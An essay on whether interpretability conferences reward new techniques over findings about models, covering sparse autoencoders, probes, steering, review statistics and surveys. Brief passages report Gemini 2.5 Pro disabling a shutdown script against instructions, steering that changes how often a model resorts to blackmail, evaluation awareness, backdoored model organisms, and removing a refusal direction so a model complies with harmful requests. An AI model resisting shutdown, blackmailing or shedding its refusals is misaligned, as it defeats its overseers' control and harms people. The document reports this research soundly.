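# Publication incentives in interpretability research: new methods versus findings about models

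## Background: interpretability papers and the complaint about them

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that explains how trained neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, represent information and produce their outputs. Engineers write the training procedure, but that procedure sets the billions of numbers that determine a network's behaviour, and nobody can explain the behaviour just by reading the numbers. The field's best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to work out the computation inside a network step by step. Wiblin, who interviewed the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, says this branch grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds within five years.

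Much published interpretability research introduces new techniques for looking inside models. Critics, many of them interpretability researchers, think the field puts too much effort into developing these techniques. They believe that conferences reward a new technique even when nobody has used it to answer a question about a model, and that convenient measurements make such a technique easy to present as progress. Judging whether they are right requires knowing roughly what the techniques do and how papers get published.

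### What researchers do with a model's activations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, using the vectors from the layer before. These vectors are called activations, and the last layer's activations determine the next token. A researcher with a copy of the model can print all these numbers, but they are unlabeled, so it is hard to find out what they represent.

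A small example can illustrate the main tools. A model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". Somewhere in the model, the activations for the two countries must differ in a way that later layers turn into different cities.

One way to look for it is to train a probe, a simple classifier that detects a named concept from activations. The researcher collects activations at one layer from many sentences, some about France and some not, and trains the classifier to tell them apart. If it also sorts new sentences correctly, the activations at that layer contain information about whether the text concerns France. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, because a probe can detect information that has no effect on any output.

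Steering comes closer to showing cause and effect, because the researcher changes the model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations or removing one from them. For example, one can average the activations for sentences about Italy, subtract the average for sentences about France, and add the result while the model processes "The capital of France is". If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", the added vector carries something that later layers use. Steering also has practical uses. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites a case in which Anthropic researchers were studying a Claude Sonnet model's evaluation awareness, its recognition that it was being tested. Simple steering worked better in that case than complex methods.

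In both of these procedures the researcher picks the concept first. A decomposition method instead splits activations or weights into parts meant to be understandable one at a time, without anyone naming the parts in advance. The present dispute centres on one such method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a large learned dictionary, using only a few entries at a time. Each entry is called a latent and is inactive on most inputs. For the sentence about France, a few dozen latents out of tens of thousands might be active. To find out what a latent responds to, a researcher reads the passages that activate it most strongly. If they all mention France, the researcher labels it "France".

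The label is a guess that still needs checking. A computer can measure, without guessing, how accurately the SAE rebuilds the activations and how few latents it uses, and researchers have proposed many SAE variants that improve one or both of these figures. Neither figure shows that the latent labelled "France" has much to do with France. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 authors from companies, universities and non-profit groups, treats sparsity (how few latents are active) as a weak proxy for whether people can understand the result.

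A study of the capitals example could therefore report that a new SAE reconstructs the model's activations with less error than an older one, or that the model retrieves the capital's name in its middle layers, at the position of the country's name. The complaint about publication incentives is that researchers get more credit for the first kind of result.

### How the work reaches its readers

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. The three most prestigious are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Each takes place once a year and has a fixed submission deadline. Several reviewers comment on each paper and score it. The authors reply, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, considers the reviews and the reply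 and recommends a decision.

Reviewing is normally double-blind, meaning that reviewers do not know who wrote a paper and authors do not know who is reviewing it (ICML, instructions to authors). ICLR (2026) reports in a retrospective on its review process that a malicious user extracted and released the names behind a large subset of submissions during the discussion period. Reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment followed. The organisers restored all scores to what they were before the authors' replies and assigned new area chairs.

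ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS each accepted about one in four submissions. ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of 24,661 papers, and ICLR accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions in the same year. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 5,290 acceptances from 21,575 submissions to its main track. Authors withdrew about 5,000 ICLR papers before a decision, so the acceptance rate was higher among the papers that remained. For ICLR, 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each.

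Reviewers are largely authors themselves. According to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, ICML requires authors to nominate a qualified reviewer with each submission, and anyone who submits four or more papers must take a reviewing or organising role. If reviewers favour new methods, authors probably do too. The written criteria are broad. NeurIPS (2026) asks its reviewers to judge quality, clarity, significance and originality, and starting this year, authors in the main track also choose a contribution type. NeurIPS expects most to choose the general type, but the 2026 list also includes theory, work designed around a real-world use, and negative results.

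There are easier ways to get work read than publishing it at a main conference. Workshops are one- or two-day meetings on narrower subjects that accept work in progress. NeurIPS chose 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals for December 2026, and each typically issues its own call for papers. ICML had 44 in July. Journals have no annual deadline and review papers as they arrive. They matter less in machine learning than in most sciences, but the two systems overlap. NeurIPS gave 88 journal papers a place at its 2026 conference, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. NeurIPS also made research slightly more accessible to people outside the field by asking for a plain-language summary of at most 150 words for each paper accepted in 2026.

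Company laboratories often publish interpretability work without anonymous conference review. Anthropic publishes much of its work as long articles on its own web pages, and the Google DeepMind team that Nanda leads announced a change of strategy in a post on a public forum, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Readers criticize such work publicly after it appears. In a comment on the DeepMind post, one reader objected that it is nearly impossible to say beforehand how the most important breakthroughs will change the world. Sharkey and colleagues note that companies also publish selectively. The lack of conference review matters for the complaint because company researchers can post a new method on the company's own site without a reviewer's approval.

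Doctoral students have good reason to learn what reviewers like, and older colleagues teach them. A doctorate lasts around five years, and the people who hire for research posts afterwards, in universities and companies, seldom have time to read an applicant's papers closely. They can quickly see on a CV that a paper was accepted at a major machine learning conference. A rejection means revising the paper and waiting for the next deadline, often months away. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) recounts how an experienced post-doc told Lipton, early in his doctorate, that a paper needed more equations. The post-doc was describing how reviewing works, without approving of it.

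Researchers have an incentive to publish many papers, as well as to get each one accepted. Agarwal and colleagues, who chaired the ICML 2026 programme, announced measures against "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme. They were writing about machine learning as a whole, and they partly blamed generative AI tools, which make papers easier to write.

### The complaint

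The complaint predates the current wave of SAE papers. In 2018 Lipton and Steinhardt wrote that peer review in machine learning "places a premium on technical novelty", and suggested that authors were making their models and mathematics needlessly complicated, perhaps to satisfy reviewers. Stephen Casper made a related criticism of interpretability research in a series of online posts in 2023, arguing that weak evaluation was holding back practical tools.

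The closest recent statement of this complaint is in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper by Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026). They write that interpretability papers can be accepted "based purely on methodological novelty", without demonstrating a use, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". They give no acceptance rates for the two kinds of paper. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) make a similar case about explainable AI, a wider field that also covers tools for showing which parts of an input influenced a prediction. They think researchers there should have settled what their methods should achieve before building them. But they exempt research on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding, which includes a good deal of mechanistic interpretability.

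Taken apart, the complaint consists of five claims:

1. Conferences favour papers that propose new methods.
2. Proxy metrics and benchmarks let researchers show that a method is better without learning anything about a model.
3. Most of the tools that researchers propose see little use afterwards.
4. Publication incentives cause this.
5. A different reviewing standard would help.

One can accept some of these claims and reject others, and they rest on different kinds of evidence. One claim is that conferences favour papers that propose new methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues found new methods in 77% of the explainability papers they sampled, which fits this claim but would also be expected if reviewers were neutral and 77% of submissions proposed new methods. To show favour, one would need to know how methods papers fare against other papers of similar quality.

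A proxy metric is an easily computed quantity that stands in for the quality researchers care about, as an SAE's reconstruction error stands in for its usefulness in understanding a model. Critics differ somewhat on what is wrong. Some object that such metrics are too easy to improve. Orgad and colleagues object that interpretability has too few agreed tests, and they want it to be more like the rest of machine learning, where a new method must beat its rivals on an established benchmark. Both could be right if the field has many metrics but little agreement on which ones matter. However, adding benchmarks would address the shortage of agreed tests but might worsen the problem of metrics that are too easy to improve.

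Whether a tool counts as little used depends on who is supposed to use it. Other interpretability researchers may build on a method for years while no engineer outside the field uses it. Sharkey and colleagues observe that few interpretability tools have been adopted in practice, but this observation does not cover use within research. A method that nobody uses again may still have given researchers the idea for a better one.

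The causal claim is probably the hardest to establish. Orgad and colleagues list obstacles that would remain even if every reviewer changed their mind. Most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's weights and activations, which companies rarely give for their strongest models, and using the methods takes specialised knowledge. Lessons from small models and artificial tasks may not carry over to realistic ones. Perhaps researchers keep inventing methods because the existing ones don't work well enough, in which case the incentives are at most part of the explanation.

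The most discussed remedy is to ask that a paper proposing a method include a worked application, which shows that the method answers a real question or solves a real problem. Orgad and colleagues offer authors a checklist that includes this kind of demonstration and a comparison with baselines, which are simpler or standard alternatives such as rewording the prompt. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* goes further and advises researchers to design new methods only after baselines have failed. Neither proposal would ban methods research. Orgad and colleagues consider some exploratory work necessary for the field even though it has no immediate use, so a reviewer applying their standard would still have to decide which papers with no apparent use to accept.

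## Methods, findings and applications: what counts as which

A reviewer deciding whether to accept a paper with no apparent use has to identify its main claim. This is often unclear from the abstract, because most interpretability papers contain a technique, some observations about a model and a few sentences about usefulness. It helps to ask which claim would have to be false for the paper to fail.

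A methods paper's main contribution is a new technique, which it claims does some job better or with fewer resources than the alternatives. The paper fails if a baseline does the job just as well. In the capitals example, the claim is that the new SAE has lower reconstruction error. That claim doesn't depend on any fact about France or Paris, but it fails if the older SAE does as well with the same training data and the same number of active latents.

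A finding is a claim about a particular model, or a class of models, that could have turned out false. It counts as a finding whether the researcher's tools are new or old. One example is the claim that a model completing "The capital of France is" retrieves the capital's name in its middle layers, at the position of "France". To test this, a researcher can run the model on the same sentence about Italy, copy the activations from those layers at the position of "Italy", and paste them into the run about France at the position of "France". If the answer stays "Paris", the claim is probably wrong.

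An application claims to have solved a problem that someone had independently of the research. Suppose a country moves its capital and a developer wants a model to stop giving the old one. A paper offering a fix fails if the model still gives the old answer, if the fix makes other answers worse, or if adding a line to the prompt works equally well. A worked application can solve a problem of this kind, but it can also answer a real question about a model. A methods paper that is expected to include one can therefore present a finding, even if nobody needs a practical problem solved.

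*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* divides contributions in nearly the same way, into methodology (how best to solve a type of problem) and understanding (insight into a phenomenon). Nanda's team considers comparison with baselines crucial for methodology, while a claim to understanding needs non-trivial predictions that come true. One of the team's own projects shows that a finding may require little technique, since the researchers never examined the model's activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, solving maths problems in a computer terminal, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was failing to reconcile the instructions to finish the problems and to accept shutdown. They then added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence. Continued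 resistance would have counted against their explanation, but the model always complied.

Many claims about models are hard to refute. Leavitt and Morcos argued in 2020 that parts of the literature build intuitions instead of stating hypotheses an experiment could disprove. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes up this criticism and says that causal and mechanistic studies do better, but it still rates their hypotheses as weakly to moderately falsifiable. Moshkovitz and colleagues also list the lack of falsifiable claims as one of the structural faults of explainability research.

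One sentence can make several claims of different strength. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers say whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. "This latent represents France" could mean that the latent is active on text about France (descriptive), that its activity predicts whether the model will answer correctly (predictive), that changing the latent changes the answer (causal), or that the researcher can trace the steps from the latent to "Paris" (mechanistic). An experiment can refute the causal claim without refuting the descriptive one, so a paper that doesn't specify which it means is hard to prove wrong.

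### Insights that lead to actions

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability research actionable if it produces insights about a model that "inform or guide actions toward non-interpretability objectives". Insights include findings, explanations of mechanisms and methods that clarify a model's behaviour, so both methods and findings can qualify. Actions are decisions that people make in response to an insight and would not have made otherwise. This condition is demanding, since outsiders can seldom tell what a developer would have done without reading the paper. Objectives could include better performance or improved safety, but not another interpretability paper.

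Orgad and colleagues grade actionability on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely a paper specifies the action, from "could inform safety research" up to exact instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action has useful results outside interpretability. They describe three combinations:

- **Low concreteness, low validation.** In 2021 Geva, one of Orgad's co-authors, and others described certain layers of a language model as a memory, in which stored patterns call up associated outputs. The work recommended no specific action.
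- **High concreteness, low validation.** Some researchers have proposed ways to check scientific models, including geophysical ones, so that people can trust their predictions. They have not yet shown that the checks help.
- **High concreteness, high validation.** Later researchers used the memory idea to edit facts stored in a model's weights and measured the results. Others extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to human players.

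They leave out the fourth combination, presumably because an action must be specified before anyone can validate it. Their companion post, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026), rates most existing research low on both scales. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of papers had at least one reviewer who called them insufficiently actionable.

The memory idea appears at both ends of this list, which makes the scales awkward to apply to it during review. The 2021 paper became useful because other people built on it, which a reviewer in 2021 could not have observed. Orgad and colleagues accept exploratory work, so a low grade on their scales is not in itself a reason for rejection.

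### Findings without actions

People usually defend unused findings by saying that their uses are hard to foresee. David Bau argued in a 2025 essay, discussed by Orgad and colleagues, that researchers do not yet know which techniques will yield actionable insights, so curiosity is a reasonable guide. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives examples. Researchers studying transformers, the standard design for language models, discovered induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Potts says this discovery led to better state space models, a rival design, and that the discovery of "register tokens" helped improve image models. These examples were chosen after they had succeeded, so they show that a finding without a use can become useful later, but not how often this happens.

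Bau and Potts still justify findings by their eventual usefulness. Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for Model Science*, come closer to valuing them as knowledge. Data scientists use interchangeable models to study data. Biecek and colleagues want researchers to use datasets to study a trained model as a scientific specimen. They propose that deep studies of single models should count as contributions in their own right, no less significant than papers introducing new methods, and they ask conferences to review them accordingly.

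Biecek and colleagues' main precedent is neuroscience, where much early knowledge came from single patients. Brenda Milner studied the patient known as H.M. for over fifty years, and his case revealed the role of the hippocampus in forming memories. Averaging over a group of patients with different injuries would have blurred the effect. In their account, researchers use single cases to generate hypotheses and group studies to test how general those hypotheses are.

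The analogy is weak in one respect, because human brains share an anatomy that evolution fixed long ago, while two language models may differ in design and training data. Biecek and colleagues respond that induction heads, which researchers described in the small model GPT-2, remain relevant to understanding GPT-4. Outside researchers can't check this directly because OpenAI has not released GPT-4's weights. But a study of one model can matter even if its findings don't generalise. Biecek and colleagues cite an analysis of models that scored well at detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays but were often picking up features of particular hospitals, such as the presence of medical devices. A hospital about to buy one of those models would want to know about this fault, whether or not other models have it.

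The two proposals lead to different judgments of the same paper. In 2023, Kevin Wang and others identified which components of GPT-2 complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Biecek and colleagues treat this work as an example of the detailed single-model study they want more of. Orgad and colleagues list it under low concreteness and low validation, but credit it with laying groundwork for later research.

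*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, raises a sharper objection to judging findings by tasks. It argues that if interpretability has to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals and need fewer resources, the research that survives will be the work that beat the baseline, which may not be the work that produced understanding. This objection has more force against a demand for practical results than against the DeepMind team's position, which allows the task to be a prediction with no use outside the laboratory. For instance, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make it comply. The team does insist that researchers not phrase their evidence purely in interpretability terms. They consider it weak evidence that a latent seems, from the text it responds to, to represent awareness of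 being tested. It is better evidence if steering with a vector built from test-related prompts changes how often the model resorts to blackmail.

### Four hard cases

**A finding valued as evidence for a method.** Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied why language models invent facts. They asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the cases in between. They then ran existing, publicly available SAEs on the activations at the last token of each name, and gave every latent a separation score:

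separation score = share of known names on which the latent is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

They reversed the subtraction to find latents that mark unknown names. To find latents that worked for every type of entity, they took each latent's lowest score across the four types and picked the latent whose lowest score was highest. One of the two selected latents is active on "LeBron James" and the other on the invented player "Wilson Brown".

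They next steered the chat version of the smaller model while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity latent made the model decline to answer almost every time, and removing that latent's direction from its weights made refusals much rarer. For comparison, they also steered with ten random latents. The larger Gemma model and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

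This is a findings paper when judged by what would make it fail. It introduces no new kind of SAE, and its central claim would have been false if the chosen latents had affected refusals no more than random ones. But Nanda, one of its authors, later wrote with his team in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the paper "mattered more" as evidence for SAEs as a tool for exploratory discovery than for what it showed about hallucination. Both descriptions can be right, since one study can support claims about both a model and a method.

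The result supports the claim about the model better than it supports the case for SAEs. The published search began with names already sorted into known and unknown, and a researcher could have trained an ordinary probe on the same labels. The case for SAEs depends on the team's account that they came across the latents by chance while using SAEs to study hallucination. That is only one success, and we don't know what they might have found with another method.

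*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), a later project by an overlapping group, supports this. It presents a detector that uses probes, with no SAE, to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is writing. On Llama 3.3 70B, a simple linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87, meaning that it scored a random invented entity above a random genuine one 87% of the time. A more elaborate version reached 0.90, against 0.71 for semantic entropy, a standard method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. The labels were imperfect (a human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50), and the researchers say that practical deployment needs more work. This is a methods paper with a worked application, and Orgad and colleagues include it among their examples of actionable research. It is unclear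 whether the entity latents deserve some of the credit. Obeso and colleagues cite them as related work, but that doesn't show that the latents influenced the detector's design.

A paper that introduces a new SAE variant typically reports lower reconstruction error than earlier SAEs and then shows several latents with attractive labels, such as France or sarcasm. The error figures support a claim about the method. The paper's claims usually don't depend on these particular latents, even though the latents look like findings, because the researchers could have chosen others from the tens of thousands available.

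Latents may be readable even if the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the latents scored about as well for interpretability as latents from trained models, and reconstruction was similar too. A latent for France could therefore reflect patterns in the text that any network passes along. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a related check to the SAE itself by fixing some of its main parts at random values instead of training them. If the usual scores show that an SAE has found features of the model, a fully trained SAE should do far better than one of these.

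A paper that introduces a variant of a method and illustrates it with a France latent contains a method and an illustration, but not yet a finding about the model. Modest extra work could turn the illustration into a finding. Researchers would state beforehand what the latent does, steer with it, and show that the model's answers about France change more than they do with random latents.

Nanda's team predicted that probes built on SAE latents would hold up better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar kinds of data, but they mostly did not. This negative result is a claim about a method, and it would not hold if the SAEs had not had a fair test, for instance because they were badly trained. It also applies only to the task tested. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the disappointing results come from tasks in which the researcher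 names the concept in advance. They think SAEs remain promising for discovering concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

Negative results also reveal an oddity in the definition of actionability. Partly because of its own negative results, the DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority, which changed what several skilled people worked on. That decision alone doesn't meet Orgad and colleagues' requirement of a goal outside the field, because it was about interpretability research. If an engineer read the same results and chose an ordinary probe to monitor a product, that decision would meet the requirement.

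A benchmark paper claims that scores on its test track something people care about. It fails if a method can score well without having that quality, or if incidental features of the test decide the ranking. Many interpretability benchmarks use model organisms, which are models trained to have a known behaviour, such as a hidden trigger or a habit of flattery, so that researchers can check whether a method detects it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined two public collections of these models and found that some training recipes had badly damaged the models' ability to chat and made their written reasoning less natural. How well a model organism had kept its general abilities also correlated with how well the logit lens, a technique for translating intermediate activations into words, recovered the planted behaviour. A method's score may therefore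 partly reflect how the test models were trained. That result is itself a finding about a class of models that exists only for testing.

### Which papers the complaint covers

The complaint that the field rewards methods over findings applies only to methods papers that propose a technique, show that it improves a proxy metric or beats similar techniques, and establish no falsifiable claim about any model. The clearest example is a paper that presents an SAE variant with appealing latents. Such papers may be entirely correct, but the objection is that they get too much credit.

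The complaint does not apply to a methods paper that also tests a finding or solves a real problem, as the hallucination detector does, however complicated the method. It also does not apply to the entity study, the shutdown investigation or the analysis of GPT-2, because their main contributions are findings, even if no developer ever acts on the GPT-2 analysis. Critics who want applications would be less satisfied with the GPT-2 paper, so a reform designed around whether developers act on results could discourage some of the research that other critics want more of. Negative results and benchmarks are also outside the complaint because they are not new ways of looking inside models, although researchers can use a benchmark to produce more of the papers that critics object to.

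Some papers are still hard to classify. A technique that halves the cost of training SAEs solves a real problem, but only for other interpretability researchers. That would not count as an action under Orgad and colleagues' definition. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team welcomes infrastructure that speeds up later work on worthwhile tasks, so for them the value of cheaper SAEs would depend on how people used them.

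## What conferences and reviewers reward

The 77% figure from Moshkovitz and colleagues is the best available count of methods papers. It covers a broader group than the complaint does, because it includes methods papers that also report a finding.

### The survey of 617 papers

Moshkovitz and colleagues started with the papers that NeurIPS and ICML accepted for 2023 and 2024 and that ICLR accepted for 2024 and 2025. They kept those whose abstracts contained "explainable", "interpretable" or the corresponding nouns. They then used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to select the papers that mainly claimed to study explainability, which left 617, and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about the papers' topics, contributions and experiments. They wanted a record of what authors claim, so they did not ask the model whether a method worked or an experiment was sound.

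By this count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution. Only 11% formally defined what they meant by explainability or interpretability, and 11% included a study with human users. Many more, 56%, tested faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation matches what the model does.

| Conference | New method | Formal definition | User study | Downstream impact | Mechanistic interpretability |
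|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 | 75% | 7% | 11% | 75% | 18% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 80% | 7% | 11% | 71% | 23% |
| ICML 2023 | 76% | 16% | 11% | 84% | 8% |
| ICML 2024 | 75% | 10% | 9% | 70% | 17% |
| ICLR 2024 | 75% | 14% | 11% | 79% | 20% |
| ICLR 2025 | 80% | 11% | 11% | 78% | 30% |
| Average of the six | 77% | 11% | 11% | 76% | 19% |
| CVPR 2025 | 77% | 0% | 19% | 85% | 8% |
| ACL 2025 | 66% | 4% | 20% | 86% | 27% |

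The share of methods papers varies little between the six main conferences, even though their topics differ a good deal. For example, mechanistic interpretability accounted for 8% of the papers at ICML 2023 and 30% at ICLR 2025.

For the last two rows, Moshkovitz and colleagues checked whether the pattern also held at two other leading conferences, CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language processing). They say they analysed 79 relevant papers from CVPR and 108 from ACL, but for most questions their percentages only fit totals of 26 and 56. With so few papers, ACL's lower share of new methods could easily be chance.

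The check on the model's accuracy was small too. The researchers drew 25 random pairs of a paper and a question, answered them by hand, and agreed with the model on 22 (88%). That is about one check per question, too few to show how accurate the model was on the question about new methods. The finding of a majority is still fairly safe, because even if 12% of the answers to that question were wrong, all in the same direction, the true share would be between 65% and 89%.

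### From accepted papers to reviewers' preferences

To produce the 77% figure, Gemini classified papers by whether they claimed a new method as their main contribution or mainly analysed existing methods. The study of how Gemma 2 recognises familiar names fits neither category, because it used existing SAEs to learn something about a model. If Gemini followed its instructions, it answered "false" for that kind of paper, and also for benchmarks, pure theory and critiques of older methods. The remaining 23% is therefore not the share of findings papers, and some of the 77% will also contain findings.

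The sample also mixes two kinds of research. Moshkovitz and colleagues distinguish explaining a model after training from building models that are interpretable by construction, such as a short list of rules that a doctor can read. Gemini classified about half of the papers as building interpretable models and only a quarter as explaining trained ones. Designing a new interpretable model almost always means proposing a method. The survey gives no separate figure for mechanistic interpretability, the field in which the argument about SAEs is happening.

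It also doesn't give a figure for machine learning as a whole. Much of the field consists of improving on earlier versions of things, so 77% might be ordinary or even low there.

The biggest gap is that the survey covers only accepted papers, so its figures can't show whether reviewers favour methods papers. If methods papers made up 60% of submissions and 77% of acceptances, their acceptance rate would be more than twice that of other papers, which would be strong evidence of favour. If they made up 90% of submissions and the same 77% of acceptances, the other papers' acceptance rate would be more than two and a half times that of methods papers.

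Limited evidence about what researchers submit comes from a workshop on explainability in practice at NeurIPS 2023. Srinivas (2026) recounts in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that several of the survey's authors organised it, explicitly asked for applications, and were surprised by how few they received. One submission described using explanations to improve solar cell manufacturing. If conferences had been rejecting many good application papers, one would expect researchers to submit more of them when a workshop's organisers asked for them. But researchers who expect reviewers to dislike applications may never start one, so the shortage of submissions doesn't show that reviewers play no part.

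The survey's figure for practical impact counts against the complaint. Moshkovitz and colleagues report that 76% of papers "demonstrate or discuss" a concrete downstream impact. They gave the model a stricter criterion, which was whether the paper claimed to demonstrate an impact through experiments, such as debugging a model, improving its performance or exposing a spurious correlation. If 77% of papers propose a method and 76% claim an impact, at least 53% must do both, and at most 24% can propose a method without claiming an impact. The complaint applies most clearly to this last group.

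Critics can answer that impact is easy to claim. A small gain in accuracy on a standard dataset would probably get a "yes" in the survey, even if ordinary retraining would have gained more. This may well be right, but it's a reason not to rely on the survey, which recorded only claims. The objection also makes it hard to accept Srinivas's summary of the same data, that very few accepted papers are written with applications in mind.

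### Novelty and "merely engineering"

Orgad and colleagues argue that incentives discourage applications, since conferences neither require them nor give them much credit. For example, a researcher who has built an SAE with lower reconstruction error might have two months left before the deadline. She could use that time to test whether the SAE helps correct outdated information in a model about capital cities. But she might find that rewording the prompt works just as well, which would weaken her paper, and reviewers were not going to ask for the test even if the SAE did better. A third comparison with rival SAEs would be safer.

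Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that the rest of machine learning has the same problem, but they think established benchmarks limit the harm there. They also deny that novelty and usefulness compete. They see an application as a stricter test of a method because it gives evidence that an insight reflects the model's real behaviour rather than an artefact of the analysis.

The argument is plausible, and the people making it include experienced interpretability researchers who have presumably received and written many reviews. But they give no acceptance rates and don't quote a review that dismisses an application as engineering.

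Reviewers at the ICML 2025 workshop flagged 21.8% of papers as insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues use this figure to argue that interpretability papers often fail to say what anyone should do with their results. It is weak evidence even for that, because one reviewer's objection was enough to count a paper. The share of papers that most of their reviewers found insufficiently actionable must be smaller. If each paper had three reviewers who judged independently, only about 8% of individual reviews would need to contain the objection to produce the 21.8% figure. On the other hand, authors who chose this workshop had good reason to stress practical use, so papers elsewhere in the field would probably do worse.

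The figure is evidence against the complaint as it applies to reviewers, because these reviewers noticed when a paper offered nothing to act on and counted it against the paper. Actionable research was the workshop's theme, so the figure doesn't show how reviewers at the main conferences behave, but it suggests that researchers will apply such a standard when organisers ask them to.

### The written criteria

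Under NeurIPS's general reviewing criteria for 2026, originality "does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method". Reviewers are supposed to ask whether a paper offers new insights, deepens understanding or highlights important properties of existing methods, and the guidelines call work that does so by evaluating existing methods "equally valuable". Reviewers can also give credit for unique conclusions about existing data when they assess significance. A paper that used five-year-old tools to establish where a model retrieves the names of capitals could do well on both originality and significance.

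Some of the other reviewing criteria suit methods better. Reviewers are told to consider whether other people are likely to use or build on the ideas, and whether the paper handles a difficult task better than earlier work did. Authors with a new method can release code and include a table of results, while those with a finding about one model have to persuade the reviewer that somebody will care. Authors who choose the negative-results contribution type face an explicitly high bar for originality and significance.

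The general criteria don't require an application either, so a paper can satisfy them without demonstrating any use. This supports half of what Orgad and colleagues say. The other half, that reviewers undervalue papers that do demonstrate a use, depends on how reviewers apply the criteria. The criteria are also newer than every paper in the survey.

### What reviewers' scores reveal

ICLR is the easiest conference to study because it publishes its reviews, including those of many rejected papers, on the website OpenReview. Its reviewers score each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution separately, then give an overall rating. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) analyses 150,634 of these reviews from 2024 to 2026. The paper is mainly a theoretical model of how journals cope with AI-written submissions, and the ICLR figures are in an appendix.

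They estimated how a paper's chance of acceptance varied with each average score, holding the other two constant and adjusting for subject area. In 2025, ICLR accepted 43% of the papers in their data that received a decision. They estimated that one extra point for contribution would raise a 43% chance of acceptance to about 92%, compared with about 84% for soundness and 65% for presentation. The order was the same in all three years, and also when they compared reviewers of the same paper, which removes the effect of differences between papers.

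This is solid evidence that acceptance depends more closely on how much a paper seems to add than on how sound it seems. It covers many papers, and the pattern is stable. It doesn't show that reviewers prefer new methods to findings, because a reviewer can give a high contribution score to a surprising fact about GPT-2. The data also cover all of machine learning, not just interpretability. And reviewers who already favor a paper may raise all of its scores to match, so the contribution score may partly reflect their overall opinion.

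In 2022 and 2023, ICLR reviewers gave separate scores for technical novelty and significance and for empirical novelty and significance. A new SAE variant would presumably score mainly on the technical scale and a discovery about a model mainly on the empirical one, though the scales don't correspond exactly to methods and findings. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) selected the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on each scale from those on which reviewers largely agreed. On both scales, ICLR rejected 99 of the 100 papers with low scores. It accepted 88 of the 100 papers with high technical novelty and 95 of the 100 with high empirical novelty.

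If reviewers valued new techniques well above new results, technical novelty should have predicted acceptance better than the novelty of the results, but it predicted acceptance slightly worse. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the critics' claim, and it counts mildly against them. I would not put much weight on it, because extreme cases are easy to predict, the two sets of papers may overlap, and most submissions fall in between.

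Liu and Zhai also found that the novelty scores are hard to separate from general approval. Of the several automatic novelty measures they tried, only one predicted the scores well. It uses a language model to read a paper alongside similar earlier papers and rate how new it is. The predictions were just as good when they replaced the earlier papers with ones retrieved for a random different paper, so the system can't have been comparing the paper with previous work. It was apparently picking up quality from the title and abstract. Among accepted papers, its ratings did not track the reviewers' scores at all. A novelty score may therefore mean little more than that the reviewer thought the paper was good.

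Reviewers use the word "novel" for more than new methods. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) includes examples of praise from ICLR 2026 reviews. One reviewer admired a new method for constraining a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Another praised a paper for defining a completely new research problem, and a third liked the use of historical archives as data. These examples don't establish how common each kind of praise is.

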